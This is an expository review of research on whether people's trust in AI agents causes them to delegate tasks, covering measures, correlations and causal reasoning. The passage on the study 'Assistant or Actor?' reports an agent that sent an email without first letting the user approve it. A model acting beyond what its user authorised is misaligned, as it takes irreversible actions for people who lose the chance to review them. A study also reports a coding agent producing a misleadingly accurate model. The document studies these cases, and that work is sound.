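# Trust and Delegation to AI Agents: Cause or Correlation?

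## What do trust, reliance and delegation mean, and what would it be for one to cause another?

Researchers who study trust in automation examine what people expect of machines that act for them, and what people then let those machines do. Early studies included pilots and industrial plant operators. Researchers now ask the same questions about users of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks and take actions as well as give advice. People who report more trust in a system tend to give it more work, although the link is weak and uneven. It is harder to establish whether trust causes them to delegate more, and the answer depends first on what "trust" and "delegation" mean.

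Suppose a programmer uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. After some weeks of approving these requests, she changes the setting to let the agent edit files without asking. She would also say she trusts it. Did she change the setting because she trusted it?

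Anthropic's usage records may suggest that trust causes delegation, but they show a setting, and the expectation behind that setting is an inference. Anthropic found that people who had used Claude Code for longer let it run without manual approval more often. In a text reprinted by The Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company interpreted the gradual shift as "a steady accumulation of trust". It also noted that manual approval is the default, so some users may simply be adjusting the product to their preferences as they get to know it. Digital Watch's headline, *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, omits this caveat.

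### Trust as an attitude, reliance as behaviour

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the most familiar definition of trust, as the attitude that "an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual could be harmed. ("Agent" here covers people as well as machines.) Both conditions matter. The programmer would not need trust if she could tell at a glance that every edit was right, or if she were working in a scratch folder she meant to delete, where a bad edit would do her no harm. Trust is also relative to a goal. She may trust the agent to rename a variable across forty files but not trust it to alter the database that holds the customer records.

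Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or letting the system act. Delegation is the form of reliance in which a person hands over a task or decision. A programmer who asks an agent how to fix a bug and then types the fix herself relies on its advice but has not delegated, because she still makes the decision and does the work. If she lets the agent edit the code but approves each edit, she has handed over the typing and kept a veto. If she turns approval off, she gives up the veto too, and she will learn of some mistakes only after the agent has made them. Much of the experimental evidence concerns advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), for example, reviews 22 studies of whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Such results may not apply when people hand an agent a whole task.

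Lee and See place trust and reliance in a sequence taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour if circumstances allow. The programmer has seen sixty edits and thinks nearly all of them were sound (a belief). She expects the agent to serve her well on this project (trust), plans to stop approving its edits (an intention) and changes the setting (reliance). The sequence can break at any step. For example, her employer may forbid the setting. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic system and mean to use it but have no time to engage it, and others for whom engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Raees and Papangelis note the opposite case, in which a person has to rely on a system she does not trust much.

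The sequence is both a set of definitions and a hypothesis about cause. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* also puts trust, an internal state, before reliance. Separating attitude from behaviour allows researchers to test that order, but the definitions alone are not evidence for it.

### How researchers measure them

Researchers cannot observe an attitude directly, so they infer it. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) found thirty measures in use, including sixteen kinds of self-report and nine kinds of behaviour. The main ones would apply to the programmer as follows.

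| Measure | What the researcher records | What can move it besides trust |
|---|---|---|
| Trust questionnaire | Her agreement with statements about the agent | Wording, memory, the interruption itself |
| Stated accuracy | Her estimate of the share of edits that are correct | Recent errors, knowledge of the task |
| Acceptance rate | The share of proposed edits that she approves | Quality of the edits, haste, fatigue |
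| Switching on | Whether she lets the agent edit unasked | Workload, default settings, company rules |
| Monitoring | How often she reads the changes or runs checks | Spare time, the cost of checking |
| Intervention | How often she stops the agent and takes over | Difficulty of the task, skill at spotting trouble |

The most popular published questionnaire is a checklist of twelve statements by Jian and colleagues, which covers reliability, integrity, and suspicions of deception and harm. Kohn and colleagues found that researchers more often write their own scale, typically a single question about how much the participant trusts the system, which makes results hard to compare across studies. A question about accuracy measures only a belief on which trust may rest. The programmer might believe that 95 per cent of the agent's edits are correct and still distrust it because of the damage the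 other 5 per cent could do.

When advice is a number, researchers can compute the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice divided by how far her first estimate was from it. If the programmer expects a job to take ten days, the agent estimates six and she settles on eight, the weight is (10 − 8)/(10 − 6), or 0.5. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI decisions understandable, have used this figure to measure trust. In *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) argue that it measures reliance.

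Researchers can collect behavioural measures without interrupting the work, and *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (2020) defends them as a practical basis for prediction where questionnaires would intrude. But behaviour depends on more than trust. Kohn and colleagues point out that busy people may rely on automation because they have no attention to spare, and that people with too little to do may check it more. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe a related problem at Cursor, which makes a coding agent. After enough requests for permission, people stop reading them carefully, so an approval rate of 98 per cent may reflect fatigue rather than trust.

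Two behavioural measures of trust can also give opposite results. Digital Watch reports that experienced users of Claude Code shift towards automatic approval but also interrupt the agent more often. Their trust has risen if we treat delegation as a sign of trust, but fallen if we treat intervention as a sign of distrust.

### When the measure contains the answer

Some researchers use reliance as the measure of trust. Scharowski and colleagues contrast two experiments. Lai and Tan asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, and defined trust as the share of cases in which people followed the machine's prediction. They found that certain explanations raised this share. Cheng and colleagues showed people how an algorithm decided university admissions, measured trust with a survey scale, and found that the explanations had no effect on it. Both results could be right, even though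 they seem to disagree about whether explanations increase trust, because Lai and Tan measured behaviour while Cheng and colleagues measured an attitude.

A correlation coefficient is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two quantities rise and fall together along a straight line. At 0 there is no such pattern, and at 1 either quantity predicts the other exactly, but no value shows which of them, if either, affects the other. If trust means the share of predictions that people follow, its correlation with reliance on those predictions is 1 by definition. Any experiment would give the same result, so the correlation can't be evidence that trust causes reliance.

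The same thing happens wherever trust is defined as delegation. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (2019) at one point describes trust in automation as "delegation of responsibility for actions" together with a willingness to accept risk, though its model treats trust as an expectation. The behavioural measures rest on the claim at issue, which *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2024) states as a principle: people who trust a system are more inclined to follow it, watch it less and delegate to it.

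Trust and reliance sometimes diverge, and researchers can find this out only by measuring both. Scharowski and colleagues cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which participants rated some decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a cross-cultural study, not yet peer reviewed, in which participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones but revised their judgements to a similar degree after advice from either. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* notes that two people may both decide to rely on a system though only one of them thinks it trustworthy.

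Questionnaires can have a milder form of the same problem. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, whose 1995 definition was the most widely used when Lee and See wrote, defined trust as a *willingness* to be vulnerable to another party's actions. In Ajzen and Fishbein's sequence, that is an intention, which is one step closer to behaviour than an attitude. Many scales mix attitudes and intentions, according to *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*. If a scale includes the statement "I would let the agent edit files without checking", people who agree with it will tend to be those who do let the agent edit files unchecked. The total score will then correlate with delegation even if the other statements are unrelated to delegation.

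If five items are uncorrelated with each other and only the one about checking correlates with delegation, at 0.5, their average correlates with delegation at 0.5 divided by the square root of 5, or about 0.22. Items on real scales correlate with each other, which changes the figure, but a single ill-chosen question can still produce a weak correlation by itself.

Everett and colleagues observe that many trust scales also measure beliefs, because they include questions about whether the system is reliable alongside questions about whether the person trusts it. They doubt that researchers can, or even should, separate the two completely. Researchers testing whether trust causes delegation would be safer leaving willingness to delegate out of the trust score and reporting perceived accuracy separately.

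### Trust as an act

Another usage treats trust as something people do. In the economists' trust game, a player receives money and may send some of it to a partner. The experimenter triples the sum, and the partner decides how much to send back. Researchers measure trust by the amount the first player sends. This is reasonable because the player, unlike someone filling in a questionnaire, has something to lose, and because ordinary speech allows "trust" to mean an act, as in "I trusted him with my keys." Some researchers have put an AI system in the partner's place. Everett and colleagues doubt that the game transfers well, because an AI system is unlikely to value money as people do. Kohn and colleagues add that people can take a risk as a gamble, without trusting anyone.

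The cognitive scientists Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone stand somewhere between the two usages. Their *Principles of trust for MAS* (multi-agent systems, 1998) treats trust as a mental state made up of beliefs and goals, whose degree is the basis for a rational decision about whether to delegate. Their *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (2000) rejects the purely quantitative view of trust that they find in economics and game theory. But *Building Knowledge Graphs About Political Agents in the Age of Misinformation* (2019) quotes a definition by Castelfranchi and colleagues in which this mental state leads to the decision to rely, and concludes that trust implies reliance. On a strict reading, a programmer who thinks well of the agent but still insists on approving every edit does not trust it.

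Somebody who calls the act of delegating "trust" can still ask whether the programmer's expectations caused it. Everett and colleagues discuss philosophers who argue that people can rely on AI but never genuinely trust it, because it lacks good will and commitments. Even on that view, people still have expectations of AI systems, and those expectations may or may not affect what they delegate. Keeping the word "trust" for the attitude just makes the causal question easier to state.

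### What an effect of trust would be

The effect of trust on delegation is the difference between what a person would delegate with higher trust and with lower trust, if everything else were the same. For example, a programmer with the same tasks, deadline, skills and agent might hand over seven of the day's ten tasks at higher trust and six at lower trust. The effect would then be one task. Nobody can observe her under both conditions on the same day, so researchers have to estimate average effects over groups of people.

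Comparing people who happen to trust the agent with people who don't does not isolate the effect of trust on delegation. Suppose trusting programmers delegate seven tasks in ten and wary ones delegate four. If the trusting group would still delegate six at the wary group's level of trust, then trust accounts for one task of the three-task gap, and the other two would remain without any difference in trust.

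A correlation between trust and delegation could reflect a common cause, a factor that affects both. For example, programmers with simpler work may trust an agent more because it does that work well, and delegate more to it because the work is dull. The correlation may also reflect reverse causation, in which delegation affects trust. A programmer might stop requiring approval for the agent's actions because the requests annoy her, see it work for a week without mishap, and only then come to trust it.

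A mediator is a variable through which one thing affects another. If a new version of the agent makes fewer errors, so that the programmer trusts it more and therefore delegates more, trust is a mediator between reliability (the share of cases in which the agent is correct) and delegation. Reliability could also be a common cause of trust and delegation. Delegating saves her more time when there are fewer errors to repair, so she may delegate more whether or not her trust has changed.

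The effect of trust on reliance may also differ between people. Kohn and colleagues describe a proposal by Lee and Moray that operators rely on automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, meaning their expectation of doing the task well without it. If both are measured on the same ten-point scale, a rise in trust from 5 to 6 would lead a programmer whose self-confidence is 5.5 to rely on the automation, but wouldn't change the choice of one whose self-confidence is 8. The average effect can therefore be near zero even when the effect on a few people is large.

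Random assignment deals with common causes and reverse causation by letting chance decide who receives a treatment. A researcher could toss a coin for each of 200 programmers to decide who sees a record of the agent's past successes. The two groups would differ beforehand only by chance, so if they later differed in delegation by more than chance could explain, the record would have to be the cause. But the record might increase delegation without changing trust, by teaching people which tasks suit the agent or by suggesting that the researcher hopes they will delegate. It is difficult to change trust and nothing else, and such an experiment supports a causal role for trust only as far as its design excludes these other explanations.

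## How strongly are trust and reliance correlated in studies of automation?

On average, people's trust in an automated system correlates only weakly with their reliance on it. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviews studies that measured both. It describes the average correlation across people as "quite low" and concludes that more trusting people do not necessarily rely on automation more. An earlier version of the review, in Patton's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, reports a mean correlation of 0.15, with individual correlations ranging from −0.23 to 0.71.

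The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with the other can account for. For a correlation of 0.15, that share is about 2 per cent. If trust and reliance both follow bell curves and we pick two people at random, the more trusting person will also rely more about 55 times in 100, compared with 50 if trust and reliance were unrelated.

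Patton searched Google Scholar, the journal *Human Factors* and the proceedings of the field's annual conference for "trust" together with "dependence", "compliance" or "reliance". Patton looked for articles in which researchers had measured trust with a questionnaire and recorded whether people switched the automation on or agreed with it. Patton counted fourteen such articles, although the table of correlations lists only twelve, and had to leave out many more because the necessary statistics were not published. Missing statistics can bias an average. For instance, Wiczorek and Meyer reported a correlation of 0.31 between trust and one form of reliance, but gave no figure for another form where the correlation was not statistically significant. Including that figure would probably lower the mean a little.

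### What went into the average

People using an alarm system can act on a warning, which human-factors researchers call compliance, or take the absence of a warning as a sign that all is well, which they call reliance, in a narrow sense of the word. Other systems have to be switched on. Patton's correlations are as follows, grouped by what people did.

| What people did | Correlations | Articles | People per correlation | Plain mean | Range |
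|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acted on a warning or recommendation | 10 | 4 | 58 to 360 | 0.13 | −0.22 to 0.45 |
| Accepted that all was well | 9 | 5 | 25 to 100 | 0.21 | 0.11 to 0.47 |
| Switched the automation on | 6 | 3 | 6 to 23 | 0.07 | −0.23 to 0.71 |
| Watched the automation (eye movements) | 3 | 2 | 6 to 35 | −0.31 | −0.41 to −0.25 |

Switching the automation on is the behavior closest to delegation, but the evidence about it is the weakest in the table. Four of the six correlations are negative. If correlations with the same sample size in the same article describe the same people, all six come from about fifty people. Three of the negative correlations come from Lee and Moray, who thought that operators weigh trust against self-confidence. If they are right, trust could matter even where its own correlation with use is near zero.

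Patton describes 0.15 as a weighted average, but the unweighted mean of the 25 correlations with reliance is 0.145, and weighting each by its number of people gives 0.165. Patton also gives 0.13 when discussing the results, without explaining the change. These discrepancies are too small to affect the conclusion.

Overlap between the rows matters more. The sample sizes add up to 2,132, but an article by Chien and colleagues supplies two correlations from 360 people and three from 120, and the groups of 120 may well be subgroups of the same 360. That article accounts for half the weight in the weighted mean. Huegli and colleagues supply six of the 25 correlations, from groups of 58 and 98 people. Averaging the correlations within each article first, then weighting the articles equally, raises the mean to about 0.23. Dropping only the 0.71 from the plain mean lowers it to 0.12. The average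 is positive and low by all of these methods, but the second decimal place isn't meaningful.

### Six people and a milk plant

The 0.71 comes from Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), which reports two of the best-known experiments in the field. Operators ran a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. They could set a pump's rate by hand or leave it to an automatic controller, and they rated how much they trusted the controller. Muir and Moray reported "a high positive correlation" between trust and use, with operators using automation they trusted and doing the job by hand when they distrusted it.

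But Patton's table also contains a second correlation from this article, −0.16, and each has a sample size of six. If six people supply one observation each, a correlation of 0.71 has a 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values compatible with the data) from −0.24 to 0.97. The experiment could have produced a correlation of 0.71 even if trust and use were unrelated.

Lee rebuilt the plant in software and ran the task again with twelve male students, as described in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). Lee excluded data from three students who let the plant crash. Among the other nine, trust in the pump correlated at 0.31 with the share of time in automatic mode. In a later experiment that produced usable data from ten engineering students, the correlation was 0.09, which Lee could not distinguish from zero.

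The correlation of 0.31 is uncertain because it comes from only nine operators, who completed 36 runs each. Lee treated the 324 runs as separate observations, which gives a confidence interval of 0.21 to 0.41. But runs by the same person are not independent. Three operators used only manual control and three used only the automatic mode, so the trust of these six could change without any change in use. If we count nine observations instead of 324, the interval widens to between −0.45 and 0.81. The right width is somewhere between these two, and probably nearer the wider one.

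### Differences between people and changes within one person

Pooling the runs also mixes two questions. One is whether people who trust a system more also rely on it more. The other is whether the same person relies on it more when she trusts it more than usual. The two correlations can have opposite signs. Suppose three programmers rate their trust in a coding agent on three days and delegate some of each day's ten tasks to it.

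| Programmer | Trust out of 10, by day | Tasks delegated, by day |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 4, 5 | 6, 7, 8 |
| B | 5, 6, 7 | 5, 6, 7 |
| C | 7, 8, 9 | 4, 5, 6 |

Each of the three programmers delegates one more task whenever her trust rises by one point, so the within-person correlation is 1. But the most trusting programmer delegates the least on average, perhaps because her work is hardest to hand over, and the correlation between average trust and average delegation across the three is −1. Pooling all nine days gives a correlation of −0.32, which describes neither pattern.

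Patton treats the correlations in the review as reflecting differences between people. Lee, following Muir and Moray's methods, pooled the runs. If Muir and Moray did the same, their correlation of 0.71 partly reflects changes within people and shouldn't be averaged with the others.

Following one programmer over time gives a better estimate of the effect of trust than comparing different programmers, because it removes stable differences between them, such as skill and temperament. Factors that change from day to day can still distort the estimate. For example, an easy batch of tasks could raise both a programmer's trust and the number of tasks she delegates.

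Most studies cannot follow such changes because participants rate their trust only once, often at the end. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) calls this a snapshot, in which two people may give the same rating even though one person's trust is rising and the other's is falling. Studies that do track trust find that it rises after the automation succeeds and drops after it fails.

Experiments can also give people systems of different reliability and compare the results. In the dissertation, Patton found that trust and reliance both tended to rise with reliability but could not quantify the relationship. Patton and Wickens later found that greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised reliance. For example, if a more accurate system raised the average trust rating by 10 points on a 100-point scale, it would raise the rate of reliance by about 5 percentage points.

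Trust and reliance can therefore move together across conditions while being nearly unrelated across people. A better system can raise everyone's trust and reliance, yet leave the more trusting half of the participants no more reliant than the rest. The two-to-one ratio should not be read as an effect of trust, because it treats a point on a rating scale as equivalent to a percentage point of behaviour. A more reliable system might also change reliance directly, whether or not trust mediates part of the change, as some studies that Patton cites suggest.

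### Trust and watching

People who trust automation more seem to look at it less. In Patton's review, the average correlation between trust and eye movements is −0.31, twice the size of the average for reliance. A correlation of that size would account for nearly 10 per cent of the variation in monitoring. Patton therefore suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust.

The average rests on only three correlations, one from six people and two from a study of 35. Patton left out a fourth, a positive correlation of 0.35 from a study by Pak and colleagues in which participants could reveal further information before deciding whether to accept the automation's advice. The exclusion is sensible, since choosing to open and interpret more information takes more effort than a glance, but including the study would halve the average to −0.14.

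Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023) combined three experiments in *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention Allocation* and found some support for the link. Operators looked at the automation less often when they had more trust in its performance. Trust in its process (how it works) or purpose (what its designers intended it to do) had no such relationship. But people may look away for reasons unrelated to trust. Patton describes an experiment by Zhang and Yang in which a heavier task load reduced the time people spent looking at the automated task but changed neither their trust nor their reliance.

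### What lowers a correlation

A correlation of 0.15 may understate how closely trust and reliance are related, partly because both are measured with random error. A programmer who rates her trust at 7 today might rate it at 6 tomorrow without having changed her mind, and a handful of decisions gives only a rough estimate of how much she usually delegates. Random errors like these pull the correlation towards zero.

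Statisticians can estimate what the correlation would be without them if they know how consistent each measure is, meaning what share of its variation reflects real differences and not random error. (They call this share the measure's reliability, which has nothing to do with how often an automated system is right.) The correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two shares:

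corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(consistency of trust measure × consistency of reliance measure)

Suppose the consistency is 0.80 for a trust questionnaire and 0.50 for a short series of choices. Then an observed correlation of 0.15 is corrected to 0.15/√0.40, or about 0.24. These consistencies are guesses, and the corrected value depends on them. The correction also assumes that the errors in the two measures are independent. If a bad mood lowers both the trust rating and the willingness to use the system that day, the shared error can raise the observed correlation.

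Limited variation in trust also lowers the correlation. If everyone in a study trusts the system about equally, trust can't do much to distinguish those who rely on it from those who don't. If trust and reliance correlate at 0.30 in a population, they would correlate at about 0.155 in a sample with half the spread of trust, even if each additional point of trust went with the same increase in reliance. Laboratory studies may well have this problem. Lee gave the pump nine combinations of control and display, eight of them faulty, yet the average trust rating in the first experiment stayed between 73 and 85 out of 100.

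*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) found that characteristics of the automation correlated with trust at 0.41 on average, compared with 0.16 for characteristics of the person. An experiment that shows everyone the same machine therefore removes the larger of these two sources of variation in trust.

Researchers also often compare a general attitude with one particular choice. A programmer may trust her coding agent but still refuse to let it make a particular change to the payment system. Her trust might better predict what she delegates over a month. If trust correlates at 0.15 with each of ten decisions, and the decisions correlate with each other at 0.2, trust correlates with their total at about 0.28.

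A person's tendency to trust anyone or anything is the most general attitude. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity* (Colquitt, Scott and LePine, 2007), a meta-analysis of trust between people at work, found a correlation of only 0.20 between that tendency and trust in a particular leader or colleague. The tendency is unlikely to predict single decisions much better.

But trust in the specific system does not always correlate much more strongly with behavior than a general tendency to trust does. In a study by Hergeth and colleagues, included in Patton's review, monitoring correlated at −0.27 with trust in the situation at hand and at −0.25 with the general tendency. With only 35 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest difference between the two correlations.

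### Trust between people

For comparison, Colquitt and colleagues studied how trust in another person relates to behavior. They combined thirteen samples, with 1,384 people, that had measured trust and "risk taking", which included delegating an important task, choosing not to monitor, rejecting safeguards and deferring to the other person. The average correlation was 0.34 (confidence interval 0.28 to 0.39), or 0.42 after correcting for noise in the measures.

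Patton's 0.15 is best compared with the uncorrected 0.34. If studies of automation use worse measures, noise could explain some of the difference, but it would have to be severe. Correction alone would raise 0.15 to 0.42 only if both measures had a consistency of about 0.36, meaning that nearly two-thirds of the variation in each was random error.

A more plausible explanation for part of the gap is that trust varies more among employees. They have different bosses and colleagues, some good and some dreadful, whereas participants in an automation experiment usually all use the same machine for an hour or two. The wording of the questionnaires probably explains little. Some of those about people came close to asking about delegation itself, including one that asked whether employees would be comfortable giving top management a critical task without being able to monitor it. But when Colquitt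 and colleagues compared such scales with others that asked about expectations, or simply about trust, most of the correlations were similar.

The stronger correlation does not settle whether trust causes risk taking. Colquitt and colleagues fitted a model that predicted risk taking from trust, the other person's perceived ability, benevolence and integrity, and the individual's general tendency to trust. With the other factors held constant, an increase of one standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) in trust was associated with an increase of 0.25 standard deviations in risk taking. Perceived ability and integrity also had their own, smaller associations with risk taking, at 0.12 and 0.15. Employees may hand work to a colleague partly because they think she is good at it, apart from any trust they place in her, and a programmer may do the same with an agent.

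## What have studies of AI agents found about trust and delegation?

When people only imagine handing a task to an AI agent, trust and delegation correlate far more strongly than the 0.15 Patton found in studies of automation. In *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, Lubars and Tan (2019) listed 100 tasks, from scheduling a meeting to diagnosing cancer, and collected 992 usable responses from Americans on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each respondent considered one task. About half imagined doing it themselves, and the rest imagined asking someone else, such as a doctor, to do it.

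Respondents chose one of four arrangements: the person works alone, the person leads and the AI helps, the AI leads and asks for confirmation, or the AI does everything. They also rated their agreement with statements such as "I trust the AI agent's ability to reliably complete the task." Agreement with that statement correlated with how much they wanted to delegate, at 0.52 among people who imagined doing the task themselves and 0.59 among the others. For trust that the AI would protect their interests, the correlations in those groups were 0.48 and 0.52. The next strongest correlation, about −0.30, was with the task's need for social skills.

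Differences between tasks explain part of this. Respondents rated the AI's ability at an average of 1.2 out of 5 for jury duty and 3.6 for scheduling an important meeting, and they wanted to delegate the meeting much more. But people also disagreed a great deal about the same task. Lubars and Tan report a coefficient of agreement of only 0.063, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If that means about 6 per cent of the variation in preferences lies between tasks, then differences between tasks can contribute at most 0.25 (the square root of 0.063) to the correlation of 0.52, and the rest must come from people answering differently about the same task.

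Some respondents may have liked AI more in general, which would raise their answers on both trust and delegation. Lubars and Tan could not check this, because each person rated only one task. Low trust was also not always the reason people chose not to delegate. Respondents rated the AI's ability to read bedtime stories to their child at 3.2, close to its rating for scheduling, but most wanted to do the reading themselves, and they rated their own motivation to do it at 4.8.

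Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, had 289 American adults who had used AI before rate nine tasks each, one from each of nine areas of life such as travel, personal finance and mental health. For each task, participants rated how much they trusted an AI agent to complete it. They also said how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do it completely, choosing from five answers ranging from "none" to "the entire amount".

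With other factors held constant, including general attitude to AI, each additional point of trust was associated with 0.47 points more delegation (confidence interval 0.42 to 0.53). In a second model, which treated the answers as ordered categories, each additional point of trust was associated with about three times the odds of choosing a higher level of delegation.

Adjusting for general attitude only partly addresses the worry that liking AI affects both answers, because someone could still like an agent that books flights and answer both questions about flights accordingly. The 0.47 also combines differences between people with differences between one person's nine answers, although Wheeler and colleagues could separate them with their data. The model also holds constant how far respondents wanted the AI to take the lead, which is close to a second measure of delegation. If trust makes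 people want the agent to lead, this adjustment removes part of the effect of trust.

### What people say and what they do

None of these respondents had to delegate anything. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company work with a coding agent. The group included five data scientists, five designers, five product managers and five software engineers. The researchers surveyed them and gave them 30 minutes to build a model to predict which employees would leave a company.

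The data did not record who had left, a fact given in the instructions, so participants had to construct a substitute measure. Without further direction, the agent would construct it from the same variables that it then used to make predictions. The resulting model looked at least 90 per cent accurate, but it had only recovered the definition of leaving that the agent had built from those variables. Fifteen participants submitted a trained model. Eleven of the models contained this error, and none of the participants who submitted those eleven noticed it.

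Ma and colleagues measured trust before the task by averaging participants' answers to four questions. Two were about trust in AI to produce reliable data analysis and in agents to work accurately without human oversight. The other two were about how comfortable participants were with delegating data analysis and high-stakes work, so half of the index already concerns delegation.

People who scored higher on this index tended to finish the task more confident in their output, with a rank correlation (which compares the order of scores) of 0.68. They also tended to be more engaged (0.62) and more satisfied with how they had used AI (0.53). But trust had no significant correlation with how complete or valid their work was.

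Ma and colleagues measured delegation on a five-level scale, from an agent working alone to one that needs continuous human involvement. Participants chose the level that described AI's role in their usual work. Two researchers then used the recordings to rate each session on the same scale. They agreed on half of the sessions and differed by one level on the rest.

Participants' answers were only weakly related to what they did. Of the twelve less expert in data science, seven were less involved than their answers had suggested, and none was more involved. One designer had described his usual work as led by the human, but he pasted the whole task description into the agent, later asked whether the result met the requirements, and sent nothing else. His notebook contained everything the task required, but he couldn't explain how the model worked.

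Some of this gap may exist because participants described their normal jobs but then worked with an unfamiliar dataset and a deadline. One data scientist said that he usually reads only the agent's summaries but starts more manually when he doesn't know the data. Still, a researcher with only the survey answers would have misjudged how much many of these people delegated. Observed involvement was also the measure that correlated with results: people who stayed more involved completed less (−0.59) and understood more (0.73).

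Ma and colleagues publish each participant's trust score and a description of how each one worked, which allows a rough comparison of trust with actual delegation. On average, the thirteen people who left the implementation to the agent had trusted it less than the six who steered it by hand. Their trust scores averaged −0.21 and 0.68 respectively, where 0 is the average for all twenty participants. The remaining participant, who refused to let the agent implement anything, scored −1.30.

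Twenty people are too few to establish a negative relationship, and Ma and colleagues treat their descriptions of how people worked as qualitative evidence. But expertise could plausibly explain the pattern. Five of the six who steered were experts in the task, and expertise correlated with trust at about 0.5. If experts trust agents more but can also direct them, while novices have to let the agent decide, expertise could hide a positive effect of trust or even reverse the correlation. The designer with the lowest trust score delegated anyway, saying she felt "uncomfortable asking AI to do it" but needed to.

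### Approval, interruption and irreversible actions

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) controlled how much participants could delegate. The study assigned 248 people to use an agent for six simulated tasks, including paying a credit card bill and booking flights. The agent, which ran on the now dated GPT-3.5, wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or change each action, some could do both, and some could do neither.

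The four groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the agent afterwards, according to a standard questionnaire. He and colleagues had chosen the sample size to detect a moderate difference, so they could have missed a small one. Because the researchers set each person's level of control, the experiment cannot show whether trust leads people to give up control.

Of the 124 people who could intervene while the agent worked, 114 corrected or replaced at least one of its proposed actions. Across the six tasks, participants specified an action themselves 445 times and gave the agent feedback 254 times. But on the three tasks where the agent's plan was flawed, between 79 and 97 per cent of the people who could not edit the plan said they trusted it to produce a correct outcome. Many people must have both trusted a bad plan and overruled the agent, though not necessarily on the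 same task.

Whether people want to approve a step seems to depend on what the step does. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages from the user's machine. The students used it to find a payment deadline, email a professor, compare internships, plan a schedule and check an assignment before submission. After each task, they rated their trust in the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting, both on a scale from 1 to 5.

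Average trust was 3.10 for the email and between 3.80 and 3.95 for the other four tasks. The wish for approval was 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the others. All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without asking. One had told it to send the email but still thought it should have let a person review the text first. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", in which people may accept that the agent did the job well but regret that it acted beyond what they would have authorised.

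High stakes alone did not produce the same reaction. The wish for approval was lowest when the agent identified which version of an assignment a student should submit. The student could lose marks for submitting the wrong version, but the agent only identified the file, and the student could check it.

Across the averages for the five tasks, trust and the wish to approve each action correlate at −0.96, but this negative correlation depends on one task, the email. Without it, the correlation is 0.40, in the opposite direction. The email was irreversible and went to another person, and the students also rated it the least successful of the five tasks. They gave their ratings after the agent had sent it, so that experience could have lowered their trust and increased their wish for approval without one causing the other. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot isolate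 which feature of the task mattered.

These studies also show why a single score is a poor measure of delegation to agents. Someone who gets advice from a machine decides only how far to follow it, while a programmer who uses a coding agent makes at least four separate choices.

| What she decides | A possible measure | How the measure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent may use | Number of folders, tools and accounts open to it | One customer database may matter more than forty test folders |
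| Which steps need approval | Share of steps that wait for her consent | She may consent without reading |
| When to interrupt | Number of times she stops the agent per hour of its work | She can stop only what she notices |
| Which irreversible actions it may take | Share that need separate confirmation | Many sessions contain no such action |

Suppose an agent takes twenty steps: it searches files in nineteen and emails a client in one. A user who requires approval only for the email has delegated 95 per cent of the steps but kept control of the one that could embarrass her. She would appear to delegate almost everything if a study counted steps, but would look cautious if it measured whether she approves important actions. If trust affects only her choice about the email, counting steps will barely detect the effect.

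People ask for such mixtures when they can describe what they want. Wheeler and colleagues classified 2,156 written answers about how an AI system should carry out a task. Nearly half asked the system to do the work itself, two-thirds asked it to assist, and about a quarter asked for both. One respondent wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

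### What usage records show

Anthropic's records of Claude Code cover far more people than any of these studies and show what people actually allowed the agent to do. According to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of the company's report, the use of automatic approval rises from 20 per cent among people with fewer than 50 sessions to more than 40 per cent among those with 750. Interruptions also rise, from 5 per cent after about ten sessions to about 9 per cent among experienced users.

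The rise in interruptions need not mean that experienced users have become more suspicious. A user who approves every step can stop a bad one by refusing it, but once she has turned approval off, she has to interrupt the agent. Turning approval off could therefore increase both figures without any change in her trust.

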